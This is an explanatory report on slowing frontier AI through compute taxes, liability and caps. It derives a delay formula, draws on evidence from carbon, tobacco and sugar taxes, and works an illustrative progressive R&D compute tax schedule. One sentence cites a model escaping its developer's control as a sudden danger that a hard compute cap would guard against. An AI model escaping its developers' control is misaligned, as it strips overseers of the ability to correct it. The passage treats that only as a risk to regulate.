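# Compute taxes, strict liability and other cost-raising measures as ways to slow frontier AI

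## How a higher cost can slow frontier AI

A cost-raising measure is a rule that makes an activity more expensive without forbidding it, such as a tobacco duty or a congestion charge. For frontier AI, the most capable AI models of their time, proposals include taxes on computing power or AI output, legal liability for the harm a model causes, compulsory insurance, and a duty to spend money on safety. Under any of these rules, a frontier developer (a company that trains such models) could go on doing everything it does now, but it would pay more and so would probably do less, or do it later.

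The usual alternative to a tax is a cap, a legal limit on how much computing a developer may use. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a tax lets the most valuable uses of AI continue and prices out the rest, whereas a cap needs some other rule for allocating the computing it allows. Legislators can roughly predict what a tax will cost the industry but not how much computing it will prevent, and the reverse is true of a cap. The blogger therefore favours caps for harms that arrive suddenly beyond some threshold, such as catastrophic misuse, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as lost jobs, but acknowledges that a tax may fail to stop the riskiest work if the developers doing it are also the ones willing to pay most for computing.

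### Externalities, elasticity and pass-through

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a tannery fouls a river, for example, fishermen downstream lose their catch. The tannery has no financial reason to count that loss, so it makes more leather than it would if it had to pay for the damage. A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, charges the polluter for the harm. If each tonne of waste destroys $50 worth of fish, the tannery pays $50 a tonne.

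For frontier AI, the externality would be the risk of accident or misuse that developers impose on everyone else, and that risk has no agreed price. A legislator can still choose a tax rate based on how much it would slow development rather than on the price of the harm. Tax designers normally try to distort a market as little as possible, but felipecalerof points out that distortion is the purpose of a tax meant to slow AI.

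How far a tax changes behaviour depends partly on price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price changes by one percent. If a café raises its prices by 10 percent and sells 5 percent fewer cups, the elasticity of demand is 0.5 (economists often drop the minus sign). The effect also depends on pass-through, the share of a tax that is added to the price buyers pay. If a tax of one dollar a bottle raises the shelf price by 70 cents, pass-through is 70 percent and the sellers bear the other 30 cents. The split depends largely on whether buyers or sellers can more easily forgo the sale.

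### Liability as a price

The prospect of paying damages also raises costs, by an amount that depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, an injurer pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so a driver who kept to the speed limit and braked promptly owes nothing to a pedestrian who ran into the road. Under strict liability, an injurer pays even if it took reasonable care. A quarry that blasts rock, for example, must pay for its neighbour's cracked walls however well it laid the charge.

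Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million, and $4 million of extra testing would halve that chance. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to run the tests, and so does negligence if a court would treat them as part of reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that runs them owes nothing for the remaining $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it bears that $5 million for every such model, much like a tax, and some models may no longer be worth training. This assumes that the firm could pay a $10 billion judgment. Lawyers call a firm that could not "judgment-proof".

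### What a frontier developer pays for

Developers spend most of their money on computing power, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion went on R&D compute, which is all the compute used to make better models, including experiments, failed runs and final training runs. Another $2.7 billion went on compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. R&D compute made up about 45 percent of expenses at MiniMax and about 59 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings provide firmer figures.

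Anthropic's compute bill has since grown to $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the company's prospectus as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company has committed to at least $542 billion of future compute and infrastructure, much of it under contracts that run for up to twenty years. A developer with such contracts cannot quickly cut its purchases in response to a tax.

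Chips account for much of this cost, though Anthropic and OpenAI own very few of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that both rent most of their hardware from cloud companies. They therefore pay for chips through the rent. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60 percent of the total cost of owning one to its servers.

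The final training run, which produces the finished model, uses only a small share of R&D compute. "Training compute" means the calculations in that run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). felipecalerof puts total R&D compute at about ten times the amount used in final runs, but acknowledges in a footnote that this figure comes from one company in one year, with some supporting evidence from China.

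The evidence for these figures is thin. Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI's investors received in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter of the year were still projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, doubled the research figure, and arrived at a total of $5 billion. The cost of the final training runs, about $500 million, is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, it is based on a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

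Using filings from the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The share at OpenAI was 9.6 percent. R&D compute spending was therefore roughly eight, four and ten times final-run spending, respectively. The ratios in FLOP are probably lower, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The ratios may also change from year to year. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

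Still, even a ratio of four matters for tax design. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, doubling the cost of final runs alone would add only about 10 percent to the R&D compute bill.

### How fast compute is growing

How long a tax delays frontier AI depends on how fast the taxed quantity was growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The compute used in frontier language models' final training runs has tended to grow four- to fivefold a year, though data on closed models are scarce after early 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

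Fourfold annual growth may not last. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's supply. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two largest developers begin with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the chip industry.

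### The delay formula

Let a developer's compute grow by a factor G every year. A tax at rate t with pass-through r multiplies the price it pays by 1 + r·t. If elasticity is a constant e, its purchases fall to 1/(1 + r·t)^e of what they would have been. The developer still reaches the old level, but only after d further years, when growth has made up the loss: G^d = (1 + r·t)^e. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay:

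**d = e × ln(1 + r·t) / ln(G)**

With G = 4, a tax of 100 percent, full pass-through (r = 1) and an elasticity of 1 (e = 1), the delay is ln 2 / ln 4, or half a year. The tax doubles the price, so the developer buys half as much compute. At fourfold annual growth, compute doubles in six months, so the developer reaches any given level of compute six months later than it would have without the tax. The table gives the delay in months for other tax rates and growth rates, keeping r and e at 1.

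| Tax rate | G = 4 | G = 3 | G = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| 300% | 12.0 | 15.1 | 18.2 |

Delay rises with the logarithm of the price, so at G = 4 a 12-month delay requires a tax rate of 300 percent and an 18-month delay requires 700 percent. The same tax causes a longer delay when growth is slower.

The formula also works for the cost of liability, insurance premiums or safety spending, expressed as a percentage of the compute bill. It doesn't work for a fixed fee, which doesn't change the price of an additional chip-hour and slows only developers that are short of cash.

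Under a constant tax, compute drops once and then grows by the same annual factor G as before, staying six months behind the old schedule. To hold growth to a lower factor g, the tax rate must keep rising, reaching ((G/g)^(n/e) − 1)/r after n years. If r and e are both 1, cutting annual growth from fourfold to twofold takes a tax of 100 percent after one year, 300 percent after two, 700 percent after three and 3,100 percent after five.

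Repealing the measure undoes even the one-off delay, because the price falls and purchases return towards their old path. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the measure is in force, so developers can exploit a backlog of improvements as soon as it is repealed. felipecalerof calls such a backlog an overhang and thinks a tax builds up less of it than a fixed cap, because developers' willingness to pay rises over time and allows some growth. For the same reason, a tax at a fixed rate slows growth less and less.

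Customers would recover from a tax even faster than developers. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a token tax (a tax on the units of text or data that a model processes for its users) that doubled the price of a given level of performance would set users back ln 2 / ln 13 years, or a little over three months.

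That figure is rough. Benchmarks measure the cost of useful work imperfectly, and the decline slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold.

### What the formula leaves out

Capability also depends on algorithms. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of A each year, capability advances as though compute were growing by a factor of G × A, and the delay shrinks to e × ln(1 + r·t) / ln(G × A). With an illustrative A of 3, the six-month delay becomes a little over three months. But developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use R&D compute. A tax that covers those experiments also slows algorithmic progress, and if that progress depended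 entirely on taxed compute, the delay would rise back towards six months. This is the main argument for taxing all R&D compute.

A developer with a fixed budget has an elasticity of 1, buying half as much compute when the price doubles, but frontier developers do not have fixed budgets. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. If it kept buying compute at its third-quarter rate, a 100 percent tax would add about $40 billion a year to its costs. Its cash could cover the tax for about three years if spending stayed constant, or about fifteen months if spending kept quadrupling, though the company has many other expenses.

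New investors could supply more money. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's expansion that institutions appear willing to lend against a developer's long-term payments, at least when suppliers such as Google and Broadcom share the risk. As new funding covers more of the tax, the effective elasticity and the delay both move towards zero.

Recent prices are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, while Anthropic was reportedly doubling its quarterly compute spending. These figures don't measure elasticity, because the developers' own demand probably drove the price up, but they give little support for assuming that e = 1.

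The delay could keep growing, rather than being one-off, if a developer's growth depends on revenue. Developers use sales to attract investment, investment to buy compute, and compute to build models that sell. A tax that reduces revenue could therefore lower G itself. If G fell from 4 to 3.8, the developer would fall about two more weeks behind for every year of its original schedule. felipecalerof accepts that this loop exists but regards it as an indirect way to control capabilities.

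### Slowing, raising money and making firms careful

Slowing AI is seldom the stated purpose of a cost-raising measure. Most AI taxes now under discussion are meant to raise money or protect jobs, and most liability bills are meant to compensate victims or make firms more careful. One measure can serve several of these aims, but it rarely serves all of them well.

Raising revenue and delaying AI are the goals that conflict most clearly. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. The delay formula illustrates the tradeoff for a 100 percent compute tax with full pass-through and G = 4. If elasticity is zero, the tax raises as much as the developer's whole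 previous compute bill but causes no delay. At an elasticity of 1, it raises half as much and delays AI by six months. At an elasticity of 2, it raises a quarter as much and delays AI by a year.

Gordon and Patel add that a tax on windfall profits would not discourage AI use, because it would not reduce the investment that produces the windfall. This may not hold for companies that spend their profits directly on more compute.

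A flat compute tax charges the same for a FLOP spent testing a model for dangerous behaviour as for one spent making it more capable, so it can slow a developer without making each model any safer. A negligence rule with a standard of care that is cheap to meet does roughly the opposite, because developers run the required tests and keep to their schedule.

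## Carbon prices, tobacco taxes and the British sugar levy

Nobody yet knows how much less compute frontier developers would buy if a large tax raised its price. But governments have taxed fuel, cigarettes and sugary drinks long enough for economists to measure how buyers and sellers respond. These taxes are also closer to a tax meant to slow AI than most current AI tax proposals are, because governments adopted them at least partly to reduce what they tax.

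### What carbon prices did to emissions

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. A government can set the charge directly as a tax, or issue a limited number of emission allowances and let firms trade them, so the market sets the price. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Most of these studies compare how emissions changed after a carbon price began with how they changed in similar places or firms without one.

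On average, the schemes reduced emissions by 10.4 percent compared with what they would have been without them. Part of that figure reflects publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect. When the reviewers kept only estimates with enough statistical power (a good chance of detecting an effect of the expected size), the average fell to 6.8 percent.

Even the smaller figure is disputed. In their main analysis, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues excluded low-powered estimates and poorly designed studies in separate tests. Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, excluded both at once and judged power by each scheme's own average effect. This left only 91 estimates, and only nine schemes still showed clear emissions cuts: eight regional pilots in China and one scheme for power plants in the north-eastern United States. Piseddu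 and colleagues attribute this to low prices, because the median was $12 a tonne and the effect of so small a charge is hard to separate from the effects of recessions, fuel prices and other policies. They add that the same noise also prevents us from concluding that carbon pricing doesn't work.

The table gives Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues' estimates for four well-known schemes, before any correction for publication bias.

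| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US power plants | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese regional pilots | under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia | $18 | 5.4% |
| European Union | $20 | 7.3% |

The schemes with the lowest carbon prices in the table had the largest emissions cuts, probably because their participants had cheap alternatives. Shale gas was driving down the price of natural gas in the United States as the north-eastern scheme began. Firms in China could reduce emissions at lower cost than firms in Europe or Canada, and they faced fewer existing energy taxes.

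Within one place, a higher price does appear to cut emissions more. Earlier reviews put the long-run price elasticity of fuel demand between 0.31 and 0.85. Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats (2025), in *Effects of Carbon Pricing and Other Climate Policies on CO2 Emissions*, used data from 121 countries between 1971 and 2016 and found that an extra $10 a tonne of carbon tax lowers emissions per head by 1.3 percent in the short run and 4.6 percent in the long run. If emissions close the same fraction of the remaining gap every year, half of the long-run effect arrives in about two years. The response is gradual partly because people keep cars and boilers for a long time, and factories keep furnaces for longer.

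### British Columbia

British Columbia introduced North America's first major carbon tax in July 2008, five months after proposing it. The rate began at C$10 a tonne, reached C$30 in 2012 and stayed there until 2018. The tax covered about 70 percent of the province's greenhouse gas emissions. Exemptions included exported fuel, shipping and flights to and from the province, and some emissions from greenhouses.

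Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, compared British Columbia with the other nine provinces between 1990 and 2016. Synthetic control, which uses a weighted blend of other provinces that tracked British Columbia before the tax, showed an average fall of 5 percent in transport emissions. Difference-in-differences showed a long-run fall of 19 percent in those emissions. Neither method showed a clear fall in the province's total emissions.

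Pretis then searched the data for sudden shifts without specifying when or where any policy had begun. The search detected an effect of British Columbia's tax on transport emissions but not on total emissions. The large shifts in total emissions were all in provinces without a carbon tax, where emission-heavy plants had closed or electricity generation had become more efficient. Pretis concludes that carbon prices have probably been too low to have much effect since they were introduced, though the sample may also be too short to reveal a modest one.

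A carbon price of C$30 a tonne is low. Canada's later federal charge of C$80 a tonne added 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol, Krugel (2025) reported in *From the gas tank to the furnace*. At the same ratio, C$30 a tonne adds less than 7 cents.

*How Do Carbon Taxes Affect Emissions?* found that British Columbia's carbon tax lowered manufacturing plants' emissions by 4 percent. It also explains how a carbon tax can reduce emissions while production rises. If the government uses the revenue to cut corporate income tax, as British Columbia did, plants have more reason to invest in equipment that emits less per unit of output. An AI tax that returned its revenue to developers in the same way could help them finance new data centres.

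### Exemptions, free allowances and leakage

The share of emissions a carbon price covers limits how much it can reduce the total. The European Union's trading system covers about 38 percent of emissions in the participating countries. If it cuts those by 7.3 percent and doesn't affect the rest, total emissions fall by less than 3 percent. A compute tax on final training runs alone would have the same weakness, since developers use most of their R&D compute for other work.

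A steelmaker that receives free allowances can still sell any it doesn't use, so it keeps a reason to cut emissions. But if a government hands out more allowances than firms need, the price collapses and firms lose that incentive. Fernández Salguero (2025), in *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, names low prices and this kind of oversupply as reasons the European system achieved less than it could have. The EU has created a reserve to address the oversupply.

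Leakage happens when a carbon price pushes production and its emissions to places without one. Estimates of its size vary widely. Murray Leclair (2024), in *Asymmetric Environmental Regulation, Interfuel Substitution and Carbon Leakage*, used a model of Canadian manufacturing to estimate that the carbon taxes in British Columbia and Quebec cut emissions there by 150 megatonnes between 2007 and 2015, but raised them by 67 megatonnes in other provinces as customers turned to untaxed firms. That increase offset 45 percent of the reduction. In the model, extending the tax to every province cuts total emissions by 21 percent, compared with 2.15 percent for the two provincial taxes. The data exclude electricity use, so the model may miss some firms that switched from fuel to electricity.

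Leakage between countries looks smaller. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD working paper on 140 countries, estimates that each extra dollar per tonne on the carbon price cuts emissions from cement and steel plants by 1.3 percent, and that trade offsets about 13 percent of such cuts. Another OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers manufacturing in 49 countries and finds that carbon taxes and trading systems raise imports and make them more carbon-intensive. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?*, by Colmer, Martin and colleagues, however, finds that the European trading system led manufacturers to cut emissions by 14 to 16 percent. The firms invested in cleaner production, with no sign of outsourcing.

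Trade barriers probably explain some of the difference, because a factory in Alberta can supply Vancouver more easily than one in Turkey can supply Munich. Computing is easier to move abroad than cement production, because a developer can train a model in another country and send the finished file home in hours. A tax on data centres in one country could therefore push much of the training elsewhere. Taxing a developer's computing wherever it takes place would prevent this, but foreign rivals would still avoid the tax.

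### Tobacco: who responds and who absorbs the tax

Evidence on cigarettes is more settled. The University of Cape Town's *The importance of price elasticity in tobacco taxation* reports that, in most estimates for rich countries, a 10 percent price rise cuts consumption by about 4 percent. For poorer countries it gives a range of 2 to 8 percent. Tobacco Tactics' *Price and Tax* estimates that the same rise cuts consumption in poorer countries by 5 percent or more on average.

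Young people respond more strongly than adults to tobacco prices. Tobacconomics' *World No Tobacco Day 2020* (2020), drawing on a monograph by the US National Cancer Institute, explains that young smokers are likely to spend a larger share of their small budgets on tobacco. They also copy their friends more, so when one teenager quits, others become more likely to quit too. In AI, university laboratories and start-ups have the small budgets, so a compute tax could discourage them at a rate far too low to deter a frontier developer.

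Manufacturers have some control over how much of a tobacco tax reaches the shop price. They can absorb part of a tax rise or "over-shift" it, raising prices by more than the tax and keeping the difference. The same company can do both, absorbing the tax on its cheapest brands, whose buyers might otherwise quit, and recovering the money from loyal buyers of premium brands. If a tax rise would add 10 percent to the price of a cheap brand and the manufacturer absorbs half of it, then at a price elasticity of 0.4, consumption of that brand falls by 2 percent instead of 4. Over-shifting discourages smoking more than the tax alone would.

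Sellers of compute could use similar tactics. A cloud company might absorb a tax for a frontier developer that could take its business elsewhere, and charge smaller customers more.

When smuggling grows, it weakens a tobacco tax and makes official sales figures exaggerate the tax's success, because smokers who switch to untaxed packets drop out of those figures without smoking any less. Records of taxed compute would be misleading in the same way if developers moved work to hidden or foreign data centres.

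### The sugar levy and its thresholds

The British government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in 2016 and began collecting it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 24p a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less than 5 grams. *Does a spoonful of sugar levy help the calories go down?* (2023) puts the top rate at about 29p with sales tax included, and ranks the levy among the largest sugar levies in any major developed country.

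The 5-gram threshold gave manufacturers a strong reason to change their recipes, because they owed 18p per litre on a drink with 5.1 grams of sugar and nothing on one with 4.9 grams. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* tracked products at one large supermarket from November 2017 to March 2020, using exempt drinks such as fruit juice and milk for comparison. When the levy took effect, the share of eligible drinks below 5 grams rose by 8 percentage points and the share in the top tier fell by 6 points.

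Many companies had reformulated even earlier, during the two years' notice. The levy cut consumption by about 6,600 calories per person a year. Reformulation accounted for more than 80 percent of the reduction, most of which came before the levy took effect. Reformulated brands typically kept their prices and sales.

Between 2015 and 2024, the volume of drinks covered by the sugar levy rose by 13.5 percent while the sugar in them fell by 39.8 percent, according to official figures published by the campaign group Action on Sugar in *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*. The figures have no comparison group, so changing tastes may explain some of the fall.

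Reformulation also created a lobby against lowering the threshold. When the UK government proposed cutting it to 4 grams, companies that had already changed their recipes complained that they would have to repeat an expensive process, BeverageDaily's *Soda taxes* (2025) reported. The government settled on 4.5 grams. Its *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* cites the technical difficulty and cost of going lower, and also announces the end of the exemption for milk-based drinks.

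A tax that began at a compute threshold would probably also lead developers to stop just below it. This kind of response made the sugar levy a success because the levy's aim was to reduce sugar. But an AI model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold may be just as capable as one trained with slightly more, particularly if the developer spends the savings on better data or more experiments. Better algorithms would also make untaxed models more capable every year. Legislators could remove the sudden jump in tax by taxing only the compute above the threshold, but developers would still gain by moving work into any category the tax left out.

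Advance notice of a compute tax could also backfire. Drinks companies used the two years before the sugar levy took effect to remove sugar, but AI developers could use the time to buy chips or bring training runs forward.

### Repeals, ballots and rebates

Several carbon prices have been short-lived. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it. Canada's federal fuel charge began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne and had reached C$80 when Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. His first act in office was to end it, according to MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon* (2025). British Columbia's premier announced that the province would also scrap its own consumer carbon tax (Andersen, *Canada to Remove Consumer Carbon Price Effective April 1, 2025*, 2025).

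Canada had tried to make its carbon charge popular by returning the money as rebates, and about 80 percent of households received more than they paid. The last instalment was C$456 for a family of four in Alberta, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

The rebates did little to raise support for carbon pricing. Political scientists surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first payments. In Ontario, only 55 percent of people knew they had received a rebate, and support ended within two percentage points of where it had started. In Saskatchewan, 75 percent knew, and support rose by five points to 32 percent. When the researchers showed some people the true size of their rebate, those people's support did not change, but they became more likely to believe that the charge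 cost them more than they got back. Party loyalty predicted opinions much better than household finances did.

Switzerland pays its carbon tax rebate as a discount on health insurance, and 85 percent of people surveyed there did not know they received it. Telling them about the rebate raised support for the existing tax but not for a higher one.

In 2016, Washington State voters rejected by a wide margin a carbon tax that would have returned its revenue to the public, although such plans tend to poll well, according to Volts, an energy newsletter. In 2018 they also rejected a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy and other environmental projects. The legislature then passed an emissions trading system without a referendum, and it took effect in 2023.

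According to Hu, in *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*, opponents of the state's carbon-pricing system forced a vote in 2024 on a measure to repeal the law and ban carbon pricing in future, but about 62 percent of voters rejected it. The system had already raised billions of dollars for clean energy and electrification, so repeal meant giving up visible projects. Voters were also keeping an existing law rather than approving a new charge, which may have mattered as much as the spending.

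Carbon prices on industry have proved more durable than those that consumers notice. Canada kept its carbon price for large emitters when it dropped its fuel charge. The OECD's *Developments in carbon pricing in 2024 and 2025* describes a mandatory trading system due to start in Japan in 2026, planned systems in Brazil, India and Türkiye, and an expansion of China's. A compute tax on a few developers would resemble an industrial carbon price, while a token tax that raised the price of a chatbot subscription would be closer to the fuel charge.

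### What carries over to frontier AI

Price elasticities for other goods give a starting point for estimating how long a compute tax would delay AI developers. If developers responded to compute prices as smokers in rich countries respond to cigarette prices, with an elasticity of 0.4, a tax that doubled the price would delay them by about ten weeks, assuming their compute use was growing fourfold a year. With an elasticity of 0.85, the top of the range for fuel, the delay would be about five months. Both estimates assume that sellers pass on the whole tax.

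The same percentage cut would delay growth much less in AI than in emissions, because compute grows much faster. If emissions were rising by 2 percent a year, a cut of 6.8 percent would offset about three and a half years of growth. If a developer's compute were growing fourfold a year, the same cut would offset less than three weeks. Slow adjustment is also a problem. If developers took two years to make half of their long-run response, as emitters appear to, their compute would meanwhile be on course to grow sixteenfold.

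Carbon and tobacco taxes also affect millions of people, some of whom are always close to changing their behaviour. A small price rise leads a few smokers to quit and a few drivers to take the bus, which together produce a fairly predictable fall in smoking and emissions. Frontier AI depends on a handful of companies, whose boards might ignore a 20 percent tax but cancel a data centre at 50 percent. An average elasticity is little help in predicting the rate at which they would do so. Reducing compute also doesn't reliably reduce danger, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

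A tax is easier to collect when there are few taxpayers. Inspectors could audit several developers and their cloud suppliers far more thoroughly than they could monitor every cigarette seller.

Competition between developers could make them either more or less responsive to a tax than smokers are. Developers value compute partly because it puts them ahead of their rivals, whereas a smoker's craving doesn't depend on how much other people smoke. If a tax covers every serious competitor, each can buy less compute without losing its place, provided it expects the others to do the same. If one well-funded rival escapes the tax, the rest have a strong reason to pay it out of investors' money and keep buying.

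## Proposals to tax training and research compute

Many supporters of a compute tax want to protect jobs or raise money. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". A few proposals aim instead to slow the development of frontier models.

### Taxes on training

One of the first such proposals came out of an AI governance hackathon soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It would tax the data used to train a model, multiplied by the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets):

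**tax = γ × parameters × bytes of training data**

The rate γ depends on the type of data. At the rate the paper uses as an example, the tax would be $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, and 73 cents for a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images. A flat charge per byte would spare such small projects much less reliably, and would make even counting the most common words on the internet ruinously expensive.

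Multiplying a model's parameter count by the amount of training data also gives a rough measure of training compute, because most models use every parameter on every piece of data during training. The data tax is therefore close to a flat tax on each FLOP of training. Developers couldn't lower the bill by training in stages, since they would owe tax on the data added at each stage.

The paper also considers a formula that rises more steeply with size, but warns that it could let more efficient models avoid most of the tax. Suppose the tax on a model of dangerous size is $1 trillion, and a researcher then finds a way to get the same capability from half the parameters. The tax would still be a prohibitive $500 billion under the flat formula, but might fall to $1 million under a steep enough one.

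Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, favours a tax that rises faster than the size of the training run. He was responding to a proposal to tax each request that a program sends to a language model. He argues that a tax on requests would fall mainly on everyday use and would push developers to build the most powerful model they could, so that each request was worth the tax. A steeply rising tax on training would instead encourage them to use smaller models for ordinary work. Mowshowitz suggests no rates, but he thinks that training runs are much easier to monitor than requests, and that inspectors who missed a run could still demand proof of payment once the model was in use.

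Both proposals tax the training of particular models, so they leave out most of the experiments that use up R&D compute.

### Calero's tax, caps and allowance

In June 2026, felipecalerof published a four-part design that covers those experiments. Although unsure whether slowing AI will ever be desirable, felipecalerof wants governments to have the means ready in case they find strong evidence of catastrophic risk, or AI begins to speed up its own development faster than society can adapt.

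The first is a progressive tax on each company's R&D compute. Small companies pay nothing, and above a threshold the rate on each additional unit rises. The tax is meant to address harms that grow gradually and that society needs time to adapt to.

A hard cap, set above the taxed range, limits the R&D compute a company may use in a year. It is meant to address dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

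A separate cap limits the compute used in any single training run. Without it, a developer that normally spends a tenth of its R&D compute on the final run could pause its experiments and train a model with ten times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is equivalent to about 20 months of growth. The training cap also takes effect immediately, whereas limits on experiments slow AI only later, when developers lack the discoveries those experiments would have produced.

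Finally, a company can earn a higher R&D cap by getting a safety case approved, which is a structured argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. This gives developers a commercial reason to pay for safety research. But the officials who approve safety cases would have to decide what makes advanced AI safe enough, a question the rest of the design avoids. Experts disagree about the answer, which is partly why the blogger prefers a general slowdown to detailed safety rules.

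Rates and caps would change as evidence came in. A central body could set them, or they could tighten automatically, for example when AI passed a specified level of usefulness in AI research.

### An illustrative schedule

The blogger gives no tax rates, so this schedule is only illustrative. Each company would pay no tax on its first $1 billion of R&D compute a year, measured at pre-tax prices, then 25 percent on the next $4 billion, 100 percent on the next $10 billion and 300 percent on anything more. The actual proposal measures compute in FLOP rather than dollars, including FLOP used in failed runs, because spending is easier to manipulate.

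Suppose a small laboratory plans to buy $1.5 billion of R&D compute this year and a leading developer plans to buy $20 billion. Suppose also that both budgets grow fourfold a year, sellers pass on the whole tax, and neither company can raise extra money to pay it. For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Under the tax, the leading developer pays $6 billion for its first $5 billion of compute. The remaining $14 billion of its budget buys another $7 billion of compute, because the tax doubles the price beyond that point. It ends up with $12 billion of compute, which it would have reached 4.4 months earlier without the tax.

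| Company and year | Planned compute | Compute bought | Tax paid | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory, year 1 | $1.5bn | $1.4bn | $0.1bn | 0.6 months |
| Small laboratory, year 2 | $6bn | $5bn | $1bn | 1.6 months |
| Leading developer, year 1 | $20bn | $12bn | $8bn | 4.4 months |
| Leading developer, year 2 | $80bn | $28.5bn | $51.5bn | 8.9 months |

The delay grows as each company moves into higher brackets, but it can never exceed 12 months, which is the delay a flat 300 percent tax would cause at this growth rate.

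A hard cap can cause a longer delay. If the cap were $30 billion in the second year and doubled annually, it would limit the leading developer to $60 billion in the third year, compared with $88.5 billion under the tax alone. The developer would then be 14.5 months behind its original schedule and would fall another six months behind every year.

The small laboratory would plan to buy $24 billion of compute in the third year, so it would face the rates the leader faced in the first year. The government could protect it by raising the bracket thresholds as fast as the industry grows, but then the leader's delay would stay at 4.4 months.

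All these delays depend on the budget being fixed. If investors covered the tax, the leading developer would keep its $20 billion of compute in the first year, pay $26 billion in tax and lose no time. A developer tied to long contracts would probably move chips from research to serving customers rather than leave them idle.

### Weitzman on prices and quantities

If a government knew exactly how much developers valued compute, it could get the same result from a tax or a cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman asked which works better when the government has to guess. If it underestimates the value of compute, it will set the tax too low and developers will buy too much. A cap keeps the quantity fixed, but may block uses worth more than the harm they cause.

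Applied to compute, Weitzman's result is:

**Δ = σ² × (c − h) / (2c²)**

Δ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about the value of compute. The slope c is how quickly the cost of giving up one more unit of compute rises as developers cut back. The slope h is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises as they expand. A tax is better when c is larger than h, and a cap is better when h is larger. The expected loss from a wrongly set tax is (h/c)² times the expected loss from a wrongly set cap, so it is four times as large when h is twice c.

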